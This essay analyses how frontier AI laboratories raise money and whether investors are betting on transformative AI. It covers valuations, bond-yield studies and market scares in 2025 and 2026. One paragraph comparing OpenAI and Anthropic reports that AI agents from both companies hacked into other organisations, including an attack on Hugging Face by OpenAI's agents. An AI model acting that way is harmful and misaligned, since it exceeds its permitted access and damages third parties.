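Here *r* is the yearly return that investors could get elsewhere at similar risk, and *n* is the number of years until the payoff.

Suppose an investor pays $1 billion for a stake that has a 2% chance of being worth $100 billion in five years and will otherwise be worthless. The expected payoff is $2 billion. Discounted at 10% a year, that is worth $1.24 billion today, so the investment makes sense even though it has a 98% chance of failing. A fund that made 50 independent bets like this would expect one to succeed, though it would have a 36% chance of losing all 50.

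Two investors can agree on a laboratory's value for different reasons. In this invented example, both value it at $1.5 trillion. All amounts are present values in trillions of dollars.

| | Expects ordinary profits | Bets on transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Value as an ordinary business | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that it builds transformative AI | 0 | 5% |
| Value to shareholders if it does | – | 20.5 |
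| Expected value | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected value if open models halve the ordinary value | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| Expected value if they halve the large prize too | 0.75 | 0.75 |

If price pressure from open models halves the laboratory's value as an ordinary business, the first investor's valuation falls by 50% and the second's by 16%. To raise $50 billion, the laboratory would then have to sell 6.3% of itself to investors like the first or 3.8% to investors like the second, up from 3.2% in either case.

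The last row is a problem for the investor-funding reply. Betting on transformative AI despite price pressure only makes sense if the laboratory could charge a great deal for that AI. If an open model followed four months later, competition might pass most of the benefit to users and leave shareholders with little. Someone who thinks AI will soon improve itself could answer that a four-month lead would then become permanent. So the reply depends on beliefs about how the race ends as well as whether transformative AI is possible.

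### Could ordinary profits justify $1.5 trillion?

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) counts stock options and restricted stock in the $1.5 trillion. Without them the figure is about $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $68 billion at an annual rate. An investor who wants a return of 10% a year for five years can work backwards from the price:

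1. The company has to be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.1⁵, or $2.42 trillion, at the end.
2. If investors then pay 25 times yearly profit, it needs a profit of $97 billion a year.
3. If it keeps 30% of its revenue as profit, it needs revenue of $322 billion a year.
4. Going from $68 billion to $322 billion in five years takes growth of about 37% a year.

The calculation assumes that Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no further shares.

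Revenue of $322 billion would be slightly less than Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in during 2024. An investor who buys at a $1.5 trillion valuation therefore has to believe that Anthropic will become one of the largest technology companies in the world. That is ambitious, but Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter alone, more than the average annual growth needed to justify the price. The forecast also doesn't require the economy to change as much as it did in the industrial revolution.

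The result depends heavily on the profit margin, which is also what open models threaten. The next table changes only the margin.

| Profit margin after five years | Revenue needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $242bn | 29% |
| 30% | $322bn | 37% |
| 20% | $483bn | 48% |
| 10% | $966bn | 70% |

To justify a $1.5 trillion valuation at a 10% margin, Anthropic would need more annual revenue than any company had earned by 2025. Investors who bought at that valuation and expected such thin margins would have to expect something close to transformative AI, or hope to sell the shares to someone more optimistic. A high valuation is thus stronger evidence of belief in transformative AI when investors expect low margins. The share price alone doesn't show what margins they expected, and Anthropic's small operating loss in the third quarter is a poor guide to its margin in 2031.

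### What OpenAI told its investors

OpenAI once advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Heise's *Investments are donations* reported that the advice stood on OpenAI's own website, next to a warning that they could lose everything. The reason OpenAI gave was that nobody knew what role money would play once artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people, existed. The warning was still there when SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, led a funding round that valued OpenAI at $300 billion, according to NDTV's *Would AGI Make Money Obsolete?*

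OpenAI's warning that money might stop mattering after AGI does not prove that its backers were paying for AGI, though supporters of the investor-funding reply could cite it as proof. It shows only what OpenAI wrote, and a company has a legal interest in warning investors about every way they might lose money. Taken literally, the warning is also a reason not to invest in AGI for profit, because even large returns would be worthless if money stopped mattering.

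OpenAI also capped investors' profits at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, according to a 2023 Economist report quoted by *Four predictions about OpenAI's plans to retain nonprofit*. An investor who wanted an expected return of 10% a year for five years would then need at least a 1.6% chance of reaching the cap, however much transformative AI might be worth. Without a cap, a much smaller chance could be enough.

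SoftBank's terms suggest that it cared what kind of claim it would have on OpenAI's profits. In 2025 it agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not become a more conventional for-profit company by the end of that year. OpenAI finished the change in time and removed its cap on investors' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, so investors gained an ordinary claim on profits without gaining control.

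Masayoshi Son, who runs SoftBank, told shareholders in June 2025 that he wanted the company to become, within ten years, the leading platform for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He compared this with the positions that Microsoft, Amazon and Google hold in today's markets. Son thus expected to profit from transformative AI much as those companies profit from existing technology, by owning a dominant platform.

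Press reports in February 2026 said that $35 billion of Amazon's planned $50 billion investment in OpenAI was also conditional, this time on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching AGI. If the reports are right, a stock-market listing alone would release the money, so the condition is weak evidence that Amazon was paying for AGI in particular.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic argued in a draft of its prospectus that AI could reshape the global economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity or the internet did, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That is roughly the definition of transformative AI. Amodei made the same case in the video Anthropic showed to investors before the sale, saying "We can create an age of miracles" (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). He also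 said in the video that Anthropic had to run a viable business.

Anthropic's prospectus describes AI that improves AI as both a business plan and a source of risk. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes two of these risks. Models that help build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect or repair, and new models could arrive too quickly for Anthropic to test them and add safeguards. Wharton professor David Hsu told CBS that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

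Like OpenAI's warning, these passages are partly legal protection. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies share listings, told CBS that companies going public routinely disclose a long list of risks. Anthropic's list is unusual because it includes "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played these risks down, and that Anthropic wanted credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

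Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares also accepted limits on how far they could push the company towards profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a special share, and a trust with no financial stake can choose most of the directors. An investor interested only in ordinary profits might therefore want a discount, or might decide that fast growth makes up for the lack of control.

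The sale went ahead at a price above the planned range, so these documents did not deter buyers. But they don't show which part of the offer attracted the buyers. Someone who ignored the statements about superintelligence and considered only sales of Claude could have paid the same price as someone who expected transformative AI.

### Laboratories with little or no revenue

Investors put a lot of money into laboratories that have no products, so they don't always wait for sales to prove that research is worth paying for. They call these new research companies "neolabs". Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 founded over two years. Together they had raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

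| Laboratory | Raised | What it plans or sells |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $7bn to $8bn | Superintelligence; no product by August 2026 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | $2bn, plus an undisclosed sum from Nvidia | Tinker, a tool for customising models |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2bn | AI to speed up science |
| Flapping Airplanes | $1.2bn | Training with less data and computing |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1bn | AI that learns without human data |
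| AMI Labs | About $1bn | AI that understands the physical world |

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) comes closest to a pure bet on transformative AI. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024. SSI said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Sutskever promised investors little. Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors* recounts that he said on a podcast that he had some promising ideas and wanted to investigate them. Investors had valued SSI at $32 billion before he made that remark.

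James Cham, a venture investor who had not put money into SSI, made an informal version of the expected-value argument when he described the company's appeal as very high risk with a chance of being "part of someone who is changing the world".

Nvidia invested in SSI in July 2026. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that it agreed only after rare access to SSI's secret research, so it was relying on more than Sutskever's reputation. Nvidia also had a separate reason to invest, because it sells the chips that SSI will use. Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026) reports that SSI expects the money to increase its computing tenfold within a year. The Economist put SSI's total funding at $8 billion, including $5 billion from Nvidia, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) gives $7 billion. Globes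 also reported that SSI might be about to show its first model, so even SSI may start selling something before it reaches superintelligence.

Most backers of neolabs have a plausible commercial reason to invest. Flapping Airplanes, for example, wants to train models with far less data and computing. Ámbito's *Neolabs* points out that companies already running AI on a large scale would pay for a method that cut their costs. Investors can also recover money from a laboratory that gives up if a larger company pays for its technology, as Google did with Character.AI.

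Some investors may be counting on reselling their shares at a profit. Huxiu's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), a Chinese version of a Forbes article, describes how Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former Google DeepMind researcher David Silver, reached its headline valuation of $5.1 billion. The company first sold $11 million of shares at a pre-investment valuation of $55 million, then about a month later sold $1.1 billion more at a pre-investment valuation of $4 billion. If it issued no other shares in between, investors paid $1.11 billion for about 35% of the company, which implies an average valuation of about $3.2 billion.

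The article says that later investors may accept such prices because they missed out on OpenAI and Anthropic, or because they hope to sell their shares at a higher price. Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia Capital, replied that the later investors had offered the high price willingly. Sequoia took part in both sales, and a person familiar with the deal said that most of its money also went in at the higher valuation. The $5.1 billion valuation is based on the price of the last shares sold, so it doesn't measure what all the backers thought the company was worth.

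Investors have also funded large losses at companies with no connection to transformative AI. Brian Merchant, writing for the AI Now Institute, places OpenAI in a tradition of start-ups such as Uber and WeWork, which investors kept funding through heavy losses in the hope that they would later become dominant. OpenAI's investors may still believe in transformative AI, but the comparison shows that they could have reason to fund its losses without that belief.

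### How far the new laboratories' money would go

The neolabs' funding is small compared with the cost of competing at the frontier. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing to train and run its models in 2025, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). SSI's entire funding would have covered about a year of that. At Anthropic's rate for the third quarter of 2026, $9.86 billion a quarter, SSI's funding would last nine to eleven weeks, and the $23 billion that all 29 neolabs had raised would last seven months.

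These comparisons are slightly unfair, because Anthropic's compute bill includes the cost of serving customers, and neolabs have few customers. Some neolabs also claim they will need much less computing. But a lab that wants to match the leaders using similar methods needs similar amounts of money.

Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, plans to use at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's new hardware, starting in 2027. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, put the cost of building a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief's Startup*. A laboratory would normally rent this capacity, but the construction cost alone, spread over five years, comes to $10 billion to $12 billion a year.

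The company tried to raise money on a smaller scale. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* reported talks to raise at least $1 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) later put the sum at $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported that in early November the company was still preparing a $5 billion round and a third of its team had left. That round would pay for five or six months of the planned gigawatt.

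AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, citing the Financial Times, lists a $1.2 billion first round for Discovery Loop, founded by Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, as investors were still putting in new money in December. Investors are clearly willing to fund research before there are sales. It is much less certain that they would provide enough to replace a leading laboratory's lost income. Anthropic's sales surplus was $10.7 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that rate everything the 29 neolabs had raised over two years would replace it for only about 13 months.

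### What interest rates reveal about belief in transformative AI

A rising share price could mean investors expect either larger ordinary profits or transformative AI. Economists have therefore looked for evidence in government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any AI company's profits.

In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a test based on real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save. In a simple version of the standard theory,

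**real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption + yearly chance of catastrophe**

where θ measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If θ is 2, expecting growth to be three percentage points faster should raise the real interest rate by six points. A yearly risk of extinction of 1% should raise it by about one point. Belief in transformative AI should therefore push rates up whether investors expect it to go well or badly.

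But real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI in that period, or markets were badly wrong. They later found that countries with faster growth, and higher expectations of growth, tended to have higher medium-term real rates. That supports the link between growth and real rates in ordinary times, though no country has yet been through anything like transformative AI.

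The link between expected growth and interest rates could weaken or reverse. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of growth. If growth gives people more of what they already have, a future dollar is worth less to them. But they might save more if growth will bring new goods, such as a medical treatment that doesn't exist yet. Investors who are unsure whether AI will make them rich or cost them their jobs may also save more as a precaution.

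In Maresca's (2025) model, by contrast, households compete for wealth before transformative AI arrives, because wealthier households will receive a larger share of its benefits. They accept lower returns on productive capital to get ahead of one another, and interest rates can rise well before any breakthrough. If the model is right, low rates are even harder to reconcile with a widespread belief that transformative AI is near.

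### Bond yields around new models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks at changes in interest rates instead of their level. If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about AI progress should move the yields on long-term US government bonds. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and holds it until it is repaid. The paper's July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

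Yields fell, the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about AI. The average drop was more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-protected bonds fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

Many other events move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi used two tests of whether the falls could be chance. One drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases. The other kept the real dates and shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days. The table shows how likely changes at least as large as those observed would be if model releases had no effect, corrected for testing many kinds of bond at once.

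| Period around each release | Random dates | Shifted yields |
|---|---|---|
| 15 trading days before and after | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| 30 trading days before and after | 13.2% | 15.0% |

The evidence is reasonably good for the shorter period but weak for the longer one. More than half of the release dates fell in 2025, often so close together that their periods overlapped.

Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public. Forecasters expected general AI sooner after 17 of the releases and later after 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17, which makes it more likely that bond investors were reacting to AI progress rather than to something unrelated that coincided with the releases.

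The investors' conclusions from the news are much less clear. In the study's simple model with θ at 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (a catastrophe or a world of such plenty that money no longer matters) by about 0.1 points. Someone who thinks investors are paying for transformative AI would have predicted increases.

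Yields could also fall for other reasons, even as investors become more optimistic about AI. Gains from AI may go mostly to wealthy people who save much of their income in safe bonds. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, economists including Howard Kung and James Paron propose instead that faster growth would improve the US government's finances and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower yield. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is correct.

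*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) extended the method to open-weight models and found that yields rose around their releases but fell around releases of closed models. Investors may have seen open models as bad news for AI progress, as the funding-cut argument would predict. Or they may have expected open models to spread the gains more widely, so that more people would be richer later and have less need to save now. The direction of the yields fits both explanations, even though they have opposite implications for how open models affect growth.

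Bond yields also reflect the views of a different group of people. The US government debt market is worth tens of trillions of dollars, and its prices depend on central banks, pension funds and foreign governments as well as investors with views on AI. Anthropic's share sale and an accompanying private placement raised $107.3 billion. A minority of investors who believed in transformative AI could supply that much money without noticeably moving long-term interest rates.

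## What happens to funding when investors turn doubtful?

Investors' confidence in AI fell in January 2025 and again in the autumn of 2026, and the leading laboratories raised money both times. Of the two largest independent laboratories, Anthropic raised about $118 billion in one week of November 2026, while OpenAI, which had just reported a much larger loss, cut its fundraising target by at least a third and then had trouble raising the smaller amount.

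### January 2025: DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 on January 20, 2025. R1 did about as well on mathematics and programming tests as o1, then OpenAI's best available model. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research.

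On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost nearly $600 billion of market value, at the time the largest one-day loss in stock-market history. Investors worried that laboratories might need fewer chips if good models could be trained cheaply, and that laboratories might earn less from their own models if anyone could download one like o1. Only the second worry fits the funding-cut argument, and Nvidia's fall probably had more to do with the first.

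Within two weeks, the large technology companies announced capital spending far above the previous year's, and raised their plans again as the year went on.

| Company | Spent in 2024 | Plan for 2025 just after the scare | Plan for 2025 by October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $53bn | About $75bn | $91bn to $93bn |
| Amazon | $83bn | About $100bn | About $125bn |
| Meta | $39bn | $60bn to $65bn | $70bn to $72bn |

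Microsoft stuck with its plan to spend about $80 billion in the year to June 2025 and ended up spending $88 billion. Shareholders did not always approve of such plans. Alphabet's shares fell about 7% the day after it announced its own, partly because its cloud business had grown less than expected.

These companies could pay from their own profits, so the independent laboratories are a better test of whether outside investors lost confidence. In early January 2025, before R1's release, the press reported that Anthropic was raising $2 billion at a valuation of $60 billion. It closed the round in March, raising $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion. Later that month, OpenAI agreed its SoftBank-led round at a valuation of $300 billion, nearly double that of the previous October.

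The scare did not reduce funding, but it was an easy test. It lasted a few weeks, and R1 had not yet cost the laboratories much revenue, so investors only had to decide whether margins might fall. Much of the spending also went on data centres for cloud customers, so that spending is weak evidence about research compute.

### Autumn 2026: a longer scare

The second scare lasted about two months, and both laboratories were raising money while it went on.

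| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 6 | The S&P 500 index of large American companies reaches a record |
| October 8 | News that OpenAI's run rate is $50bn, not $70bn |
| November 5 | The Nasdaq 100 index of technology shares falls 6.4% |
| November 6 | OpenAI receives the first $11bn of its new round |
| November 12 | Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia's chief executive |
| November 18 | Anthropic prices its shares at $83 |
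| November 23 | Nvidia reinstates Huang |
| December 1 | News that OpenAI has given investors more time to join its round |
| December 3 | Anthropic's shares close at $121.04 |

OpenAI's revenue caused one of the early falls in share prices because it was lower than investors had estimated. The Nasdaq closed down 1.4% on October 8, with Nvidia down about 3% and Oracle more than 5.5%, according to 鲍 in *相差200亿！OpenAI营收被爆巨大预期差*. Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus* explains that investors had added estimated sales through cloud partners to OpenAI's revenue to compare it with Anthropic's, because only Anthropic counts such sales in full. OpenAI had lost no customers, but investors had less reason to believe that demand for AI was growing as fast as they had thought.

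Nvidia's shares started falling in early October too, as investors grew wary of high valuations and the industry's borrowing. The fall sped up when its CEO, Jensen Huang, resigned over a scandal about his private life. Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* reports that Nvidia then had its worst week since 2008. By November 20, its shares were 47.5% below their October peak and the S&P 500 was 11.6% below its record, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*.

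Open models played a small part in this episode. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* lists cheaper open-weight models among the risks to Anthropic, alongside insiders selling their shares and a slowdown in building data centres. The episode is therefore evidence of how laboratories fare when investors have doubts of any kind, but not of how much doubt open models alone would cause.

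### OpenAI's smaller round

In September, OpenAI sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. By early November, it had lowered the target to $15–20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Nairametrics (2026), citing Bloomberg, names Coatue Management and T. Rowe Price among the investors who supplied the first $11 billion. Interfax-Ukraine, citing CNBC, reports that OpenAI raised $15 billion.

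The Financial Times reported on December 1 that OpenAI had extended the deadline because demand was weaker than it expected. Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026), which summarises that report, notes that OpenAI's rounds since ChatGPT's launch had usually exceeded their targets.

OpenAI's difficulty had more to do with the amount of money raised than with the valuation. To raise $20 billion, it would have to give up about 1.6% of the company at the lower valuation and 1.4% at the higher one. The lower valuation was still 47% above the $852 billion at which OpenAI had raised $122 billion in March. Investors would not have paid that if they had turned against loss-making laboratories in general.

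The missing $10 billion to $15 billion is about three or four months of OpenAI's adjusted operating losses. The March round was several times larger, so the shortfall is less serious than it would be for a company with no reserves. Around the start of October, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, called the company well capitalised, according to 鲍. OpenAI also plans to borrow, though Exame points out that the company has no rating from the main credit agencies, which could make its loans more expensive.

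### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic priced its IPO during Nvidia's worst week. It sold shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold far more of them than it first intended, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

The banks managing the sale then used an option to buy another 147 million shares. Anthropic (2026) announced that this brought the offering to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion. About $2 billion of this went to the founders for their own shares, and the company received $91.6 billion. It raised another $26.0 billion through a private placement, a sale to selected buyers outside the public offering. In total, Anthropic took in $117.6 billion before fees, enough to pay for almost three years of computing at its third-quarter rate.

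The seven buyers in the private placement were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. All sell computing, chips or parts for chips, so they stand to gain when Anthropic spends more. But the public offering was more than three times as large, and its success does not depend on suppliers' motives.

Investors ordered more than $500 billion of shares in Anthropic's IPO, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut*. That figure overstates demand, because investors who expect to get only part of their order usually ask for more than they want. Still, Anthropic could clearly have sold more shares than it did.

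Before the sale, Anthropic's expected valuation fell from up to $2 trillion in early October to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion later that month, after the company briefed investors on its finances (The Paypers, 2026). It fell again to between $1.2 trillion and $1.3 trillion after technology shares dropped on November 5, and some investors suggested $1.1 trillion.

Margins may have contributed to the October cut, since it followed a briefing on the accounts. But those accounts also showed enormous compute commitments, and technology shares were falling at the same time. A general fall in the market prompted the November cut, which took roughly another 14% off the valuation within days. Buyers then paid $1.5 trillion after all. Investors have a reason to sound doubtful before a seller sets its price, so the lower estimates may partly have been bargaining.

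Trading since then has been just as erratic. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day, November 19. They first closed below the $83 offer price on November 24, at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). They touched $73.85 the next day, then rose for six sessions to a record, as CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported. On December 3 they closed at $121.04 (UA.News, *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*), which was 46% above the offer price. That valued Anthropic at about $2.2 trillion including stock options and restricted stock, more than investors had expected before the scare.

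The shares gained 64% in the eight days from the low to the December 3 close. Anthropic published no new quarterly accounts in that time, so the gain can't have been a response to margins. A laboratory that needed money in late November would have faced very different terms from one that could wait until December.

### Were investors rewarding better margins?

Some investors told the Financial Times they objected to OpenAI and Anthropic having such similar valuations when their losses were so different, according to Exame. OpenAI's operating loss for the third quarter was about $13.5 billion, including stock-based pay, and Anthropic's was $567 million. Revenue grew by about half at both companies that quarter, so faster recent growth doesn't explain the preference for Anthropic.

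| | OpenAI's round | Anthropic's share sale |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised for the company | $15bn | $117.6bn |
| Valuation | $1.25tn | $1.5tn |
| Third-quarter revenue at an annual rate | $40bn | $68bn |
| Valuation per dollar of that revenue | $31 | $22 |
| Third-quarter operating loss | $13.5bn | $0.6bn |

Investors valued OpenAI at $31 for each dollar of annual revenue and Anthropic at $22, but most of this gap may come from accounting. Investors estimated that counting sales through cloud partners raised OpenAI's run rate from $50 billion to $70 billion, or by 40%. If the same adjustment applies to the revenue used in the valuation, OpenAI's figure also falls to about $22. This suggests that investors paid about the same price for each company's revenue, despite the difference in losses.

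Investors showed their preference for Anthropic in how much stock they would buy at that price. Anthropic had more orders than shares, while OpenAI had difficulty selling $20 billion of stock. The market as a whole therefore probably thought OpenAI was worth less than $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI might have filled its round easily at a low enough price. Investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to accept less when it lists, according to Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*.

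Some investors supplied $15 billion despite the losses. They may have been making an ordinary commercial bet on better margins later, since OpenAI told them to expect revenue to grow from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027.

### Other differences between the two companies

OpenAI and Anthropic differed in several other ways that could explain why one found it easier to raise money.

Investors can sell Anthropic's shares on Nasdaq the same day they buy them, but those who buy into OpenAI may have to wait until it lists, which it has put off until 2027. Many funds can't hold unlisted shares, and others limit how much of their money they put into them. This could explain much of the difference in the sums the two companies raised, even if investors thought equally well of both.

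OpenAI had also raised $122 billion in March, so many of the investors most willing to back it already owned a large stake. They had to decide whether to buy more just as Anthropic was offering the first listed shares in a frontier laboratory. Two people told Reuters in October that OpenAI was hurrying to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing, according to The Paypers. The two companies were seeking money from some of the same investors, so some of the money Anthropic raised may otherwise have gone to OpenAI.

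Safety incidents probably hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic. AI agents from both companies had hacked into other organisations, but the best-known case was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. WGCU reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's listing after that attack, and that California sued OpenAI over it in the week of Anthropic's sale. OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet the company's safety standards. Investors could have worried about lawsuits and delayed products without considering margins.

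Technology shares fell after the midterm elections of November 3, as investors expected the new Congress to regulate AI companies more strictly. That could explain why money was harder to raise in general, but new rules would apply to both laboratories.

OpenAI had already lowered its target by November 6, so Huang's resignation can't explain the cut, though it may have made the round harder to complete. Nvidia helps finance its customers, and an analyst quoted by Hindustan Times puts its investments in them at $55 billion and its guarantees at a further $111.3 billion. Daily Sabah's *Markets cheer Huang's return to Nvidia top but questions remain* reports that shares in companies Nvidia had invested in rose when he returned, but did not recover all their losses since he left. However, Anthropic managed to sell its shares during the same crisis.

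With only two companies and this many differences between them, nobody can work out how much of the gap came from margins. A better comparison would be between two listed laboratories with similar growth and safety records, or between one laboratory's fundraising before and after a large fall in its margins, but neither comparison is possible yet.

The episode counts against the most extreme version of each position. OpenAI raised $15 billion at a higher valuation than in March while spending more than twice what it earned, so a laboratory can attract new money without covering its costs. But some investors held back because of those losses, so margins still mattered to them.

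### Evidence from the 1990s technology boom

The dot-com boom and bust offers evidence from many more companies. In *Financing Innovation and Growth*, Brown, Fazzari and Petersen (2009) studied 1,347 listed American companies in seven high-technology industries, including software, drugs and electronic components, from 1990 to 2004. They tested whether a company spent more on research when it took in more cash from its business or from selling new shares, after allowing for its earlier research spending, sales and conditions in its industry that year.

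Both sources of money affected research at young companies, those listed for 15 years or less, but neither had a significant effect at mature ones. The effect on young companies was large enough that changes in the supply of finance could explain most of the rise in American research spending in the 1990s.

This supports the funding-cut argument in one respect. Young companies' research depended on their cash flow, so investors cannot always have replaced lost income. But the results also show that enthusiastic investors can pay for a lot of research. New shares financed a large part of the boom, and that money became scarce when share prices collapsed. A laboratory today would be in the most danger if open models cut its income when investors were already losing interest in AI.

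The study's main weakness is that a promising idea may lead a company to earn more, attract investors more easily and do more research. Brown and colleagues used earlier values of each company's finances to reduce this problem, but no such method removes it completely. The companies were also far smaller than today's laboratories, and few of their investors could have hoped for a prize as large as transformative AI.

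Cash reserves can protect research for a while. Brown and Petersen (2011) found in *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* that young companies drew on their reserves to keep research spending steady as share sales boomed and collapsed between 1998 and 2002. They estimated that this reduced the swings in spending by about 75%.

Anthropic now has a very large cash reserve. Even if its growth stopped, the cash it held in September would last until late 2029. On the same assumptions, the money from its share sale would carry it past the end of 2030. So if investors' enthusiasm fell sharply in 2027, Anthropic would not have to cut research straight away. OpenAI loses far more each quarter and would have to return to investors sooner.

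### Training plans after the scare

On November 30, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had postponed the start of pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and better protect its trained parameters from theft. It also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment.

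Anthropic had received $117.6 billion only ten days earlier, so it probably wasn't using safety to cover for a lack of money. It also moved staff as well as the date, which fits the safety explanation. The delay of at least six weeks is not much shorter than the two months the whole frontier would lose in the earlier example, where every laboratory cuts its research compute by 20%.

OpenAI's plans would be a better test, since it is the laboratory that raised less than it wanted. By July, OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centres (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), so any effect could take a long time to appear. If OpenAI books computing as far ahead as Anthropic does, a shortage of money in November 2026 would first reduce its orders for late 2027 and 2028.

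## Who else pays for frontier training?

Google and Meta could keep training frontier models even if model prices collapsed, because advertising pays for their research. Other funders depend more on AI labs' sales than they appear to. Chip and cloud companies invest in labs that are also their customers, and lenders count on labs to pay for rented computing power. Governments care less about profit margins, but their known direct contributions are small.

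### Advertising pays for Google and Meta

Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in $82.0 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Anthropic's research compute cost at least $5.9 billion in the first half of the year, or about $3 billion a quarter. Google could pay for that much research compute with less than 4% of its advertising revenue.

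Google would also have a reason to train models that nobody paid for directly. Its search engine, which brings in most of its advertising revenue, uses its Gemini models. Even if open models drove the price of API access to almost nothing, Google would still need good models to stop people taking their questions to ChatGPT.

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and sells little access to its models, so lower model prices would barely affect its revenue. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the recently launched Muse Wonder as the company's first frontier model.

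But both companies now spend more than their businesses bring in. The table compares them with SpaceX, which owns the laboratory xAI. The figures come from Meta (2026) and from Gerut's (2026) *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Alphabet | Meta | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $127.6bn | $64.6bn | $14.6bn |
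| Capital spending | $51.4bn | $34.9bn | $19.6bn |
| Capital spending as a share of revenue | 40% | 54% | 134% |
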